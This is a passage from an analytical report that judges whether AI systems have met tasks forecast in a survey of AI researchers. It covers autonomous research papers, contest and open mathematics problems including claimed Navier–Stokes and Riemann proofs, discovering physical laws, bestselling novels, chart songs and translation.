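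"Could be accepted" is therefore a poor test if it means only that a paper has some chance, because the task would then get easier whenever reviewing got worse. The phrase "of a quality that" suggests a better reading, in which the paper must be about as good as those the conference normally accepts. A lab could test this by announcing in advance how many papers it would submit, keeping people from picking out the best ones, and comparing its acceptance rate with the conference's usual rate.

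Kirgis and colleagues avoided the problem by having people who had already studied a question judge the agent's answer to it. They found two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the findings. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles what a model can handle. For each question, the agent had $3,000 to spend on Claude, credit for renting processors, and full access to the web. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

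The paper on personas scored 2 and the one on tables scored 1. The graders, David Africa and Viet Nguyen, praised the literature reviews and noted that the agents' starting ideas were much like their own. Each paper contained a minor finding of some interest. But Africa found the choice of experiments "bizarre", and Nguyen objected that the agent had tried a few signals inside the model, found nothing and concluded that no useful signal existed.

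The records of the runs show that the agents started with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were weak. The agent working on the personas question had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after five. Neither agent spent even half of its budget for using Claude. Both had other AI systems review their drafts, and their own reviewing agent recommended rejection in all fifteen rounds. They responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats rather than designing better experiments. Both final papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without reading them.

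The experiment is small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Africa is an author of both the evaluation and one of the original papers. But the papers scored 1 and 2, so the graders would have to be heavily biased for an acceptable paper to score that low, and the AI reviewers had criticised many of the same faults. The choice of model was not decisive either, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions. The agents also had more help than the survey's task allows, including a 24-hour extension and a request to rewrite their papers more clearly.

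If AI reviewers can recognise bad research better than agents can avoid producing it, as one finding suggests, a lab could improve the agents by using the reviews as a training signal. Kirgis and colleagues warn, however, that they had only two papers, both bad, so the reviewers may simply reject everything.

**What the labs claim.** In July 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped its researchers fine-tune a smaller model, Luna, and had saved them several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document published with the model does not mention this. The work also gave the agent a score to improve, and agents already do well at tasks of that kind. For example, they have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models, where every attempt gets a clear result.

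In October 2025, OpenAI announced goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The word "intern" suggests an assistant working under people's direction, whereas the survey's task is to produce a complete study from one sentence without human help. The second goal is closer to that task, and its date is about fourteen years before the survey's 50% date for a single paper. Neither goal is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do.

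The verdict is **not met**. Sakana's system passed review only at a workshop, Zochi had human help, and the agents that experts judged by main-conference standards clearly failed. A reader who takes "could be accepted" to mean any real chance of acceptance might call the task disputed. The verdict could change soon, because the most careful test covered only two questions and used models that are no longer the strongest. The task is not late, since its 50% date is 2042.

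## Mathematics and physical laws: contest problems, new theorems and a famous open problem

Mathematics was one of the fields where AI improved fastest after the survey. The surveyed researchers had expected AI to manage two kinds of research mathematics last among the 39 tasks. They thought AI could write a bestselling novel by 2033, at least 12 years before it could prove theorems fit for a top journal.

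| Task | 50% date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2033 or earlier, 30th of the 39 | Met |
| Work out the equations of a virtual world | 2035 | Probably met |
| Prove new theorems fit for a top journal | 2045 | Probably met |
| Solve a long-standing open problem | 2050 | Probably met |

Grace and colleagues again give no figures for the 25–75% ranges.

### Matching the best Putnam entrants

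The Putnam is a yearly contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Contestants have six hours for twelve problems, each worth 10 points, and must prove their answers. Most contestants score only a few points. The survey's task is to perform as well as the best human contestants.

| Contest | System | Result | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 118 of 120 points | Marking reported by DeepSeek |
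| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 (ByteDance) | 11 of 12 problems | Lean |
| December 2025 | AxiomProver (Axiom) | 12 of 12 problems | Lean |
| December 2025 | Numina-Lean-Agent | 12 of 12 problems | Lean |

The best human score in 2024 was 90, far below that of DeepSeek's model. But the contest's graders did not mark the model's answers, and DeepSeek published the result nearly a year after the contest, when solutions had long been online.

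The 2025 results are stronger evidence because the systems attempted new problems and wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This makes generous marking unlikely, although someone still has to check that the Lean version of each problem matches the original. Twelve complete proofs would earn full marks, so no contestant could have done better.

The task sets no time limit and doesn't rule out human help in preparing the questions. AI had therefore **met** it by December 2025, even though the systems had more time than human contestants. Seed-Prover, for example, took up to nine hours. This milestone almost certainly came early, since the researchers had expected 29 other tasks to come first, including fine-tuning a language model.

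### Theorems fit for a top journal

For this task, the AI must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish today, "including generating the theorems to prove". Neither a single proof nor a series of answers to questions chosen by people would be enough.

Early claims of this kind did not hold up well. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to an account reposted by SoylentNews, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that he marks a problem "open" when he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. A few months later Google DeepMind tried a Gemini-based system on 700 Erdős problems that the site listed as open. It found solutions to 13 of them, of which eight were already in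 the literature and five were apparently new.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

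If each family answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems. That is enough to count as "routinely", since human mathematicians also fail at most of the open problems they try. The *Annals of Mathematics*, perhaps the most selective journal in the field, publishes only a few dozen papers a year, so even if only one family in ten were both correct and important enough to appear there, the release would fill about a year of the journal.

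**"Publishable".** Some of the claimed results would certainly interest a top journal, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. It is much less clear how many of the results are correct. Less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. A company representative said, according to the same report, that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification. Many of the others have Lean proofs.

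The writing is a problem too. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that a mathematician looked up a manuscript on a problem that had long interested him and found it so hard to follow that he would have rejected it at once as a referee. This matters less for the survey's task, which requires publishable theorems and doesn't mention the write-up. Someone could rewrite a correct proof of an important theorem and then publish it.

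**"Autonomously".** OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. OpenAI did not publish the prompts either, although its advisory group of mathematicians had recommended that AI companies do so.

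The release falls short on the clause "including generating the theorems", because OpenAI chose the problems. The model may have had some freedom within them. One manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely linked to the prime numbers, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. This is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, so either a person or the model must have decided that the 7/8 bound was worth proving. But according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, this result was one of the exceptions to the fixed procedure behind most of the others, and a person edited the write-up.

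To meet the task's full wording, a lab could have one agent propose theorems, another prove them and a third judge which ones a journal would want. The judging is the least certain step. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents were bad at deciding which machine learning ideas deserved more work, and taste in mathematics may be just as hard to train. But the lab could generate thousands of candidates and keep only the best, and many important theorems are natural extensions of known ones. The task is **probably met**, though this relies on a guess that the model's taste is good enough. If it is, the task became feasible about 19 years before its 50% date.

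### A long-standing open problem

For this task, the AI must solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems "without more input from humans". The survey gives two examples of such a list. One is the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. The other is the book *Unsolved Problems on Mathematics for the 21st Century*. Since these are only examples, solving another old and well-known problem would also count.

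**The Navier–Stokes claim.** On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", its best public model, had solved one of the Millennium problems. The problem concerns the equations that describe how the velocity *u* of a fluid changes over time:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here *p* is the pressure, *ν* the viscosity (how strongly the fluid resists flowing) and *f* an outside force. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a singularity or blow-up.

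The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Under A and B, flows without an outside force always stay smooth, either in unbounded space (A) or in space that repeats periodically (B). Under C and D, a flow can break down in those same two settings, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims to prove C and D.

The force can be chosen freely, but the rules forbid it from becoming infinite. Putting a motion that reaches infinite speed into the equation gives the force that would produce it, but that force would normally become infinite too. The difficulty is to find a motion for which the other terms grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex in a fluid that starts at rest. The vortex spirals inward, stretches into a thin thread and spins ever faster,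 while its energy stays finite.

People were involved throughout the search:

- On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI's researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups for a proof of smoothness and others for a breakdown.
- Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity or outside force, in around 50 hours.
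- The researchers then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other problems, gave them the solution to the easier one and switched to a newer version of the model when it became available.
- They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. The successful group had received guidance of this kind.
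- On 5 September, after about 88 hours, a group of around 10,000 agents found the proof. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version.

OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

If this account is complete, the researchers supplied no mathematical ideas and only decided where to use the agents and how to spread the agents' ideas. But the survey's wording makes no exception for such decisions, so the Navier–Stokes result does not strictly meet the task. Automating them looks like much less than a year's work, because an agent already did the summarising and the rest was mostly noticing which problem was going well.

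There is also a dispute about where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on related problems for almost a year and had put their drafts into Codex. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster as saying he asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI has since denied that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Training on other people's work would not break the survey's rule, which only covers input after the AI has received the list. But it would make the result weaker evidence of what the model can do with a problem nobody is close to solving.

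Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 dense pages. The Lean version was the main reason for confidence until October, when a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that it does not match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the proof that Lean checked is not the one mathematicians have been struggling to read.

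The Clay Institute will not consider awarding the prize before late 2028 at the earliest, because a solution must first have been published for at least two years and mathematicians must generally accept it. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

**Other candidates.** AI has also played a large part in several other claims since September:

| Claim | People's part | State of checking in late November 2026 |
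|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician steered the work for about six weeks | Lean specialists certified it |
| Yang–Mills theory, first half of the problem | OpenAI has said little | Five physicists accepted the Lean version |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Two mathematicians worked with AI | Nobody outside the team had reported a check |

Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, as 17 million lines of Lean code that he had written with Claude. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They made four checks:

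- The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independent programs checked the proof itself. Two of these programs come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

This is the most thoroughly checked of the big claims, but it clearly does not meet the task's condition on human input. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which Alpöge does not yet fully understand.

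The Yang–Mills result is incomplete in another way, because OpenAI's model proved only the first of the problem's two parts. It proved that the theory physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces is mathematically sound. Edward Witten, who helped formulate the official problem, thinks the second part is probably "pretty far off", according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

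The most likely way to meet the task outright is through a less famous problem. If OpenAI's description of its October release is accurate, one agent with one prompt has solved many old problems, and a single correct solution would be enough. On 26 October, OpenAI followed it with claims on two more well-known questions, the Kakeya conjecture about rotating needles and the Exponential Time Hypothesis about the speed of algorithms, and released the model's output for both. Outsiders can check a proof, but they have only the company's word that nobody helped to find it.

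The task is **probably met**, though a reader who gives most weight to that gap could call it disputed. The case for feasibility holds even without OpenAI's word about single prompts. Lean specialists have confirmed that a mathematician working with AI can now prove the Riemann hypothesis, and by OpenAI's own account, Navier–Stokes took only a modest amount of steering. The best labs could very likely remove the remaining human help within a year, at least for some problem on a long list. To settle the question, a lab could let outside mathematicians pick the list, start the system and check that nobody intervenes.

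The forecast was about 24 years too late. An exponential curve that gives a 50% chance within 27 years gives only about a 7% chance within the first three. A few very early answers may have raised the real aggregate forecast somewhat above that. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median answer in AI Impacts' next survey, from December 2024, was about 2054, so the error did not shrink as the date approached.

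### Why mathematics moved faster

The most likely explanation is that mathematical work is easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones, so developers need a reliable way to tell success from failure. A computer can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, and Lean can check a whole proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, learned by trying to prove large numbers of statements in Lean. In 2024 it helped to reach the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. There is no comparable test for a novel, and a machine learning experiment may take days and give an ambiguous result.

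Checking also helps after training. If a system can recognise an argument that works, producing thousands of flawed ones first wastes only computing time. This helps a company that can run 10,000 agents at once. OpenAI has not released the model behind its recent results, so it is hard to know how much of its success comes from better training and how much from the amount of computing.

The AI systems also built on extensive human work. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. The Yang–Mills proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. Some famous problems may have stayed open because few people were willing to spend years on long, difficult calculations. AI is well suited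 to such calculations, but its record on them is weaker evidence of how it would do on problems that need an entirely new idea.

The respondents may have assumed that the tasks hardest for people would also be the last ones AI could do. Todd says he made a related mistake by expecting a larger gap between solving very hard problems with known answers and finding something new. On FrontierMath, a collection of such problems with known answers, the best AI score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, and the first claim on a Millennium problem came that same month.

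### The equations of a virtual world

In the last task, the AI spends time in a virtual world and must then write down "the differential equations governing that world in symbolic form". In the survey's example, a game engine follows Newtonian mechanics exactly, and the AI works out the laws of motion by experimenting with a ball.

A simple version takes only a few steps. Suppose the AI drops a ball from 5 metres and records its height every tenth of a second:

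| Time (seconds) | Height (metres) | Fall since last reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 5.000 | |
| 0.1 | 4.951 | 0.049 |
| 0.2 | 4.804 | 0.147 |
| 0.3 | 4.559 | 0.245 |

Each fall is 0.098 metres longer than the one before. Dividing this difference by 0.1² gives an acceleration of 9.8 metres per second squared, so the height *x* obeys d²x/dt² = −9.8. The AI could find the other laws in the same way, by throwing the ball sideways, changing its mass and letting it hit other objects.

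Measurement errors make this much harder. If the reading at 0.1 seconds is wrong by one centimetre, the first estimate of the acceleration changes by 2 metres per second squared, or about 20%. A virtual world can avoid the problem by providing exact positions, but an AI that only sees the screen has to estimate them.

Programs could do parts of this long before the survey. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University published a program that found equations of motion from recordings of swinging pendulums, though people had set up the experiments. In 2025 a group at Peking University presented AI-Newton, which started without any laws of physics. It rediscovered Newton's second law, the conservation of energy and the law of gravitation from simulated mechanics experiments.

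Newton's laws are in language models' training data, so a model could recite them without deriving them from the game engine. NewtonBench, a benchmark from October 2025, avoids this problem by altering the laws. In its 324 tasks, agents choose their own experiments in simulated systems from 12 areas of physics and must find the changed formula. The best models often succeeded with simple systems but did much worse when the systems were more complicated or the measurements noisier. Most of the answers are single formulas rather than differential equations, so even a perfect score would not complete the task as the survey words it.

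The difficulty of the task depends on the world. The survey's example is about as simple as possible, with exact laws and a ball to throw. A lab could connect an agent to an engine that runs such a world, let it record positions and use existing software to fit the equations. The lab could also alter the laws to prove that the agent was not reciting them. That seems well within a year's work, so the task is **probably met**, about nine years before its 50% date. "Not met" would be a reasonable verdict if the AI must handle any modern game, with water, cloth and collisions, from the picture on the screen alone.

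## A bestselling novel and a hit song

Two of the 39 tasks depend on whether people would buy a story or a song in large numbers, and a third depends on whether they would mistake a song for the work of a particular artist. No program can check a novel or a song the way Lean checks a proof.

| Task | 50% date | Verdict | Another reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate a new song by a particular artist | 2028 or earlier, 11th of the 39 | Untested | Lenient: probably met |
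| Compose a Top 40 song | By about 2030, 20th | Probably met | Strict: not met |
| Write a bestselling novel or short story | About 2030, 26th | Disputed | Lenient: probably met |

Grace and colleagues give a year only for the imitation, which their preprint lists among the tasks that AI has at least a 50% chance of achieving by 2028. The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers* puts the novel at around 2030, eight years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The Top 40 song comes before the novel in the chart of forecasts, so its forecast date is no later than about 2030. The chart gives no figures for the 25–75% ranges.

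### What "good enough" means

The novel or short story must be "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list", and the song "good enough to reach the US Top 40". Both phrases describe quality, but the charts measure success. The *New York Times* ranks books by sales. The survey doesn't name a music chart, but the natural choice is the top 40 of the Billboard Hot 100, which covers all genres. Exame's *Qual a música mais ouvida da semana?* (2026) explains that Billboard compiles it from streams, radio audience and sales.

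An author's fame alone can make a book a bestseller. In 2013 J. K. Rowling published a crime novel under a new pseudonym, Robert Galbraith. It sold modestly until a newspaper revealed that she had written it, and then it became a bestseller.

Publishers also have a legal reason to refuse AI novels, however good they are. US law gives no copyright to text that a machine generated without enough human authorship, as SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) points out, so a publisher that pays for such a book may be unable to stop others from copying it. The absence of an acknowledged AI novel from the bestseller list is therefore weak evidence that AI can't write one good enough. A song's chart position can also be a misleading sign of its quality, because a well-known singer or a public scandal can push a mediocre song up the chart.

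None of the three wordings forbids human input, unlike the wordings of the seven tasks added in 2023. A person may choose the subject and pick the best of many drafts, but the AI must do the writing. In the Top 40 task, the AI must also "output the complete song as an audio file", so a hit that an AI wrote and a person sang would not count.

### The novel

The best evidence on quality comes from short passages. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) describes an experiment in which readers compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by an AI, and chose the one that was better written and the one that was closer to a given author's style. Of the readers, 28 had trained in creative writing on a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) course, and 516 were general readers with a college education. Together they made 10,920 judgments. When the AI models had received only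 a prompt, the two groups disagreed:

| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Preferred the human text about six-fold | No clear preference |
| Quality of writing | Preferred the human text about eight-fold | Chose the AI text in 50–62% of trials, depending on the model |
| Agreement on quality within the group (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.41 | 0.08 |

In the paper, readers preferred the AI's text after the AI had trained on authors' books. A lab that wanted a bestseller could train a model on recent bestsellers.

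General readers matter more for this task because they buy most of the books on the list. But they hardly agreed on which excerpts were better, so their slight preference for the AI text is weak evidence that many of them would buy the same book. Preferring one excerpt to another is also much easier than finishing a novel and recommending it to friends.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, offer an explanation for the split. They analysed five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 judges, and found that one group of readers, mostly non-experts, cared about readability and rich language, while another, mostly experts, cared more about how a story develops its themes and varies its emotions and rhetoric. A language model can write readable, rich prose one paragraph at a time, but themes have to develop over a whole story. A typical novel runs to 80,000 words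 or more, so a test on excerpts leaves out much of what could go wrong.

Nobody appears to have run a blind comparison of complete novels. The closest evidence comes from several books whose authors have been accused of using AI.

The most valuable was *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, a first crime novel by Jerry Falade, a graduate student in Texas. Fourteen publishers bid for it in July 2026, and an imprint of Macmillan won with a reported $2 million to $2.4 million, according to PYMNTS's *The Real Question Isn’t Whether AI Wrote It*. Falade's agents then withdrew the book because they could not verify that he had written all of it. He denies the allegations and points to dated drafts, notes and messages. Nobody has established that an AI wrote the book. If one did, fourteen publishers were willing to bet their own money that an AI novel would sell very well. Publishers often misjudge sales,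 but their bids would still be strong evidence that the book was "good enough".

*Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard, got further. Ballard published it herself in February 2025, and it came out in Britain that November. Hachette cancelled the US edition in March 2026. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, estimated that 78% of the text was AI-generated, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. The *New York Times* analysed the book itself and found gaps in logic and too many melodramatic adjectives. Ballard says an acquaintance who edited the book used AI. Whether or not AI wrote the flawed passages, a major publisher bought the novel despite them.

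The closest candidate for an AI-written bestseller is *Daggermouth*, a self-published dystopian romance by H. M. Wolfe that Simon & Schuster later bought. It has "consistently topped bestseller lists", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos*, which does not name the lists. Tuhin Chakrabarty of Stony Brook University ran the book through the AI detector Pangram for a research paper that has not yet been peer-reviewed, and *The Atlantic* then wrote that the book had hallmarks of AI use. Wolfe denies using AI. Simon & Schuster stands by her and objects that such detectors produce false positives, while Pangram's chief executive says outside studies have confirmed its accuracy. Even a perfect detector could not show who invented the plot and characters, or how much a person rewrote.

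Such disputes have continued. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that Kathryn O'Connor Mertens has drafts and handwritten notes to show that she wrote *Wild Horse Country* herself. Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026) reports that a German publisher cancelled a novel by Thélyson Orélien over undisclosed AI use. The same report, from a company that sells AI writing software, includes the author Coral Hart's claim to have written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names. She advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI. If her figure is right, AI can help produce complete novels in large numbers, though the figure doesn't show how well they sell. If many authors follow her advice, an AI-written bestseller could appear without the public knowing.

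The verdict is **disputed**. AI may already have done the task if the accusations against *Daggermouth* are true and one of the lists it made was the *New York Times* list, but the accusations remain unproven. "Probably met" is a reasonable lenient verdict, especially as the wording allows a short story, which avoids most of the difficulty of length. A lab could train a model on bestsellers, generate thousands of manuscripts and let ordinary readers choose among them, though the winner is less certain to hold readers' attention for 400 pages. A publisher could test this by sending readers unlabelled AI novels along with advance copies of its likely bestsellers, and comparing how many people finish and recommend each book.

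### The Top 40 song

Many reports of AI "topping the Billboard chart" are about much smaller charts than the Hot 100.

| Song | Highest place | Billboard chart | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let Go, Let God", Xania Monet (2025) | 21 | Hot Gospel Songs | Telisha Jones wrote the lyrics |
| "Walk My Walk", Breaking Rust (2025) | 1 | Country Digital Song Sales | Unknown |
| "Rubberz", Fenix Flexin (2026) | 58 | Hot 100 | Disputed |

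Xania Monet is an invented singer. Jones writes her lyrics and makes the rest of each song with Suno, a program that generates complete songs, according to Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026). Monet's songs also reached Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart, according to Music Times' *How AI-Generated Songs Are Changing the Music Landscape and Challenging Musicians* (2026).

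Breaking Rust is a cowboy singer with no known human behind the voice. The credited songwriter otherwise appears only in connection with another AI project, according to TRT World's *AI-generated country song tops US digital sales chart*. "Walk My Walk" topped a chart of paid country downloads, which a song can lead with few buyers because most people now stream their music. The same is true of Apple's iTunes sales chart, which "Celebrate Me", by an AI act called IngaRose, topped in April 2026. But Breaking Rust also had more than 2 million monthly listeners on Spotify, according to Thubron's *This AI country singer just became Billboard's number one*, so an AI act can find an audience without a famous name.

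**"Rubberz".** The strongest candidate is an imitation of 1980s British synth-pop that the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin released in June 2026. It reached No. 58 on the Hot 100. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot 100 Hit* (2026) sets out the evidence that a program called Treblo generated it:

- The producer Medasin used Treblo to make very similar vocals, and it repeated themes from the song's lyrics.
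- A file containing part of the song had "Sonauto", Treblo's former name, in its filename.
- Treblo's own detector rated the song "very likely Treblo". The company puts the detector's false-positive rate below 1 in 10,000.

Treblo's co-founder Ryan Tremblay said his program had probably generated the whole track, according to Gazetteer SF's *How San Francisco gave ‘Rubberz’ its bounce*. He has a commercial interest in a hit, but his claim fits the other evidence. Fenix Flexin first said he had recorded the song like all his others. On 7 August he changed his account, XXL's *Fenix Flexin Insists He Never Denied Using AI to Create ‘Rubberz’* reports. He said he had never denied using AI and had only said that it had "nun to do" with the recording. If he sang it, the song does not meet the task's requirement for complete audio.

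Fame and promotion helped as well. He was already known as a member of the group Shoreline Mafia, his label Empire is a growing independent company, and the argument over AI kept the song in the news. If an unknown artist had released the same recording, it might have drawn few listeners.

On a strict reading, the task has not been met. No fully generated song appears to have entered the top 40 of the Hot 100, and the highest position reached appears to be 58. There is also some reason to doubt the quality of most AI music. Music Times cites a Suno pitch deck that puts the program's output at 7 million songs a day, so even a handful of hits would be a tiny fraction of the total. Thubron reports that AI music made up 0.5% of streams on Deezer, a streaming service, in June 2025, and that about seven in ten of those streams were fraudulent. Real listeners' streams of AI music would then have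 been only about 0.15% of all streams. But the Deezer figures are from before any of the three songs in the table had charted, and most AI songs have nobody to promote them.

The verdict is **probably met**, because the survey's test is about what the best-resourced labs could do. Treblo had four employees. If its free program produced most of a song that reached No. 58, a leading lab with a year and thousands of songs to choose from could very likely produce one good enough to reach No. 40. The task would then have become feasible by mid-2026, up to four years before its 50% date.

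The chart may become a poorer guide. Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) reports that new labelling and chart rules single out AI-generated recordings but ignore AI-assisted songwriting. If such rules keep generated recordings off a chart, their absence won't be evidence of their quality. Producers also have good reason to hide AI use. Brooks's *On America's First AI-Generated Chart Hit* describes a common practice of generating a song, then having people play or sing the parts that might reveal it was generated. Listeners can't detect this, so the Top 40 may already contain songs that AI largely wrote. Those songs would not meet the survey's wording, because people made part of the audio.

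### A new song by a particular artist

The last task is to produce a song "indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist". The survey's example is a song that "experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by Taylor Swift". The song doesn't have to be good, as long as it could pass for one of the artist's own.

The best-known listening test does not settle this. In November 2025 Deezer and the polling company Ipsos found that 97% of listeners could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music in a blind test, according to Music Times. Someone who guesses on a single track is right half the time, so the 97% almost certainly means that listeners had to judge several tracks correctly to pass, not that they were wrong about 97% of tracks. More importantly, the participants were members of the public who were asked whether a person had made the music. A devoted fan comparing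 a song with an artist's whole catalogue has far more evidence to judge by.

The evidence about experienced listeners is informal, and it suggests the opposite. Some listeners suspected "Rubberz" from short clips before its release. All the musicians interviewed for POW's *Did Fenix Flexin Make the Song of the Summer—Or Did AI?* (2026) believed that Fenix Flexin had used AI, though they disagreed about how much. But they had already heard the accusations, and the song sounds nothing like his earlier work, which would make anybody suspicious. The song also came from a small company's program that wasn't imitating any particular artist.

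Voices, at least, can come very close. In 2025 "I Run", by the British duo Haven, was gaining listeners fast enough to threaten the Hot 100. Haven had made its lead vocal with Suno's help. The singer Jorja Smith complained that the voice sounded like hers, and Spotify and other services removed the song. Brooks doubts that Haven was even trying to imitate her. Suno blocks requests that name an artist, but in Brooks' experience most of its female voices still resemble Billie Eilish, Taylor Swift or Rihanna. A resemblance strong enough for a complaint is not proof that experienced listeners would be fooled, and a convincing imitation also needs the artist's habits of melody, lyrics and production. (Synthetic speech, where the survey asks for a recording that an expert can't tell from a voice actor's, is an easier case because it needs only the voice.)

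The verdict is **untested**, because the task specifies a particular kind of listener and nobody appears to have given such people a blind test. A lenient reader could say "probably met", since a lab could train a model on all of Swift's recordings and keep only its most convincing songs. The obstacles are largely legal, so they don't count against feasibility. For a fair test, an artist could lend several unreleased songs, and producers and long-time fans could try to pick them out from a model's imitations.

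## Translation, speech and telephone banking

Six of the tasks involve ordinary written or spoken language. Five of them compare AI with different kinds of people: a bilingual amateur, a team of experts, a typical listener, a voice actor and a bank's telephone staff.

| Task | 50% date | Verdict | Another reasonable reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a passage aloud like a voice actor | 2028 or earlier, 6th of the 39 | Probably met | Strict: untested |
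| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2028 or earlier, 7th | Probably met | Lenient: met |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2028 or earlier, 9th | Probably met | Lenient: met |
| Provide telephone banking | 2028 or earlier, 15th | Disputed | Strict: not met |
| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 2028 or earlier, 16th | Untested | Lenient: probably met |
| Translate a newly discovered language | Between about 2030 and 2033, 27th | Untested | Lenient: probably met |

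Grace and colleagues give no years for these six, so the limits again come from the order of the tasks in their chart.

### Ordinary translation

The AI must translate about as well as a person who is "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". It must do so for most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic.

Most research compares machines with professional translators, a higher standard than the survey's untrained bilingual. In a blind test of English news translated into Czech, published by Popel and colleagues in *Nature Communications* in 2020, judges thought the researchers' system preserved meaning better than a professional agency did, but found the agency's Czech more fluent. In 2024 Yan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with translators at three levels of experience, translating between Chinese and English, Russian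 and English, and Chinese and Hindi. GPT-4 made about as many errors as the junior translators and more than the experienced ones. A junior professional should be at least as good as an untrained bilingual, so the task was probably feasible for these languages at about the time of the survey.

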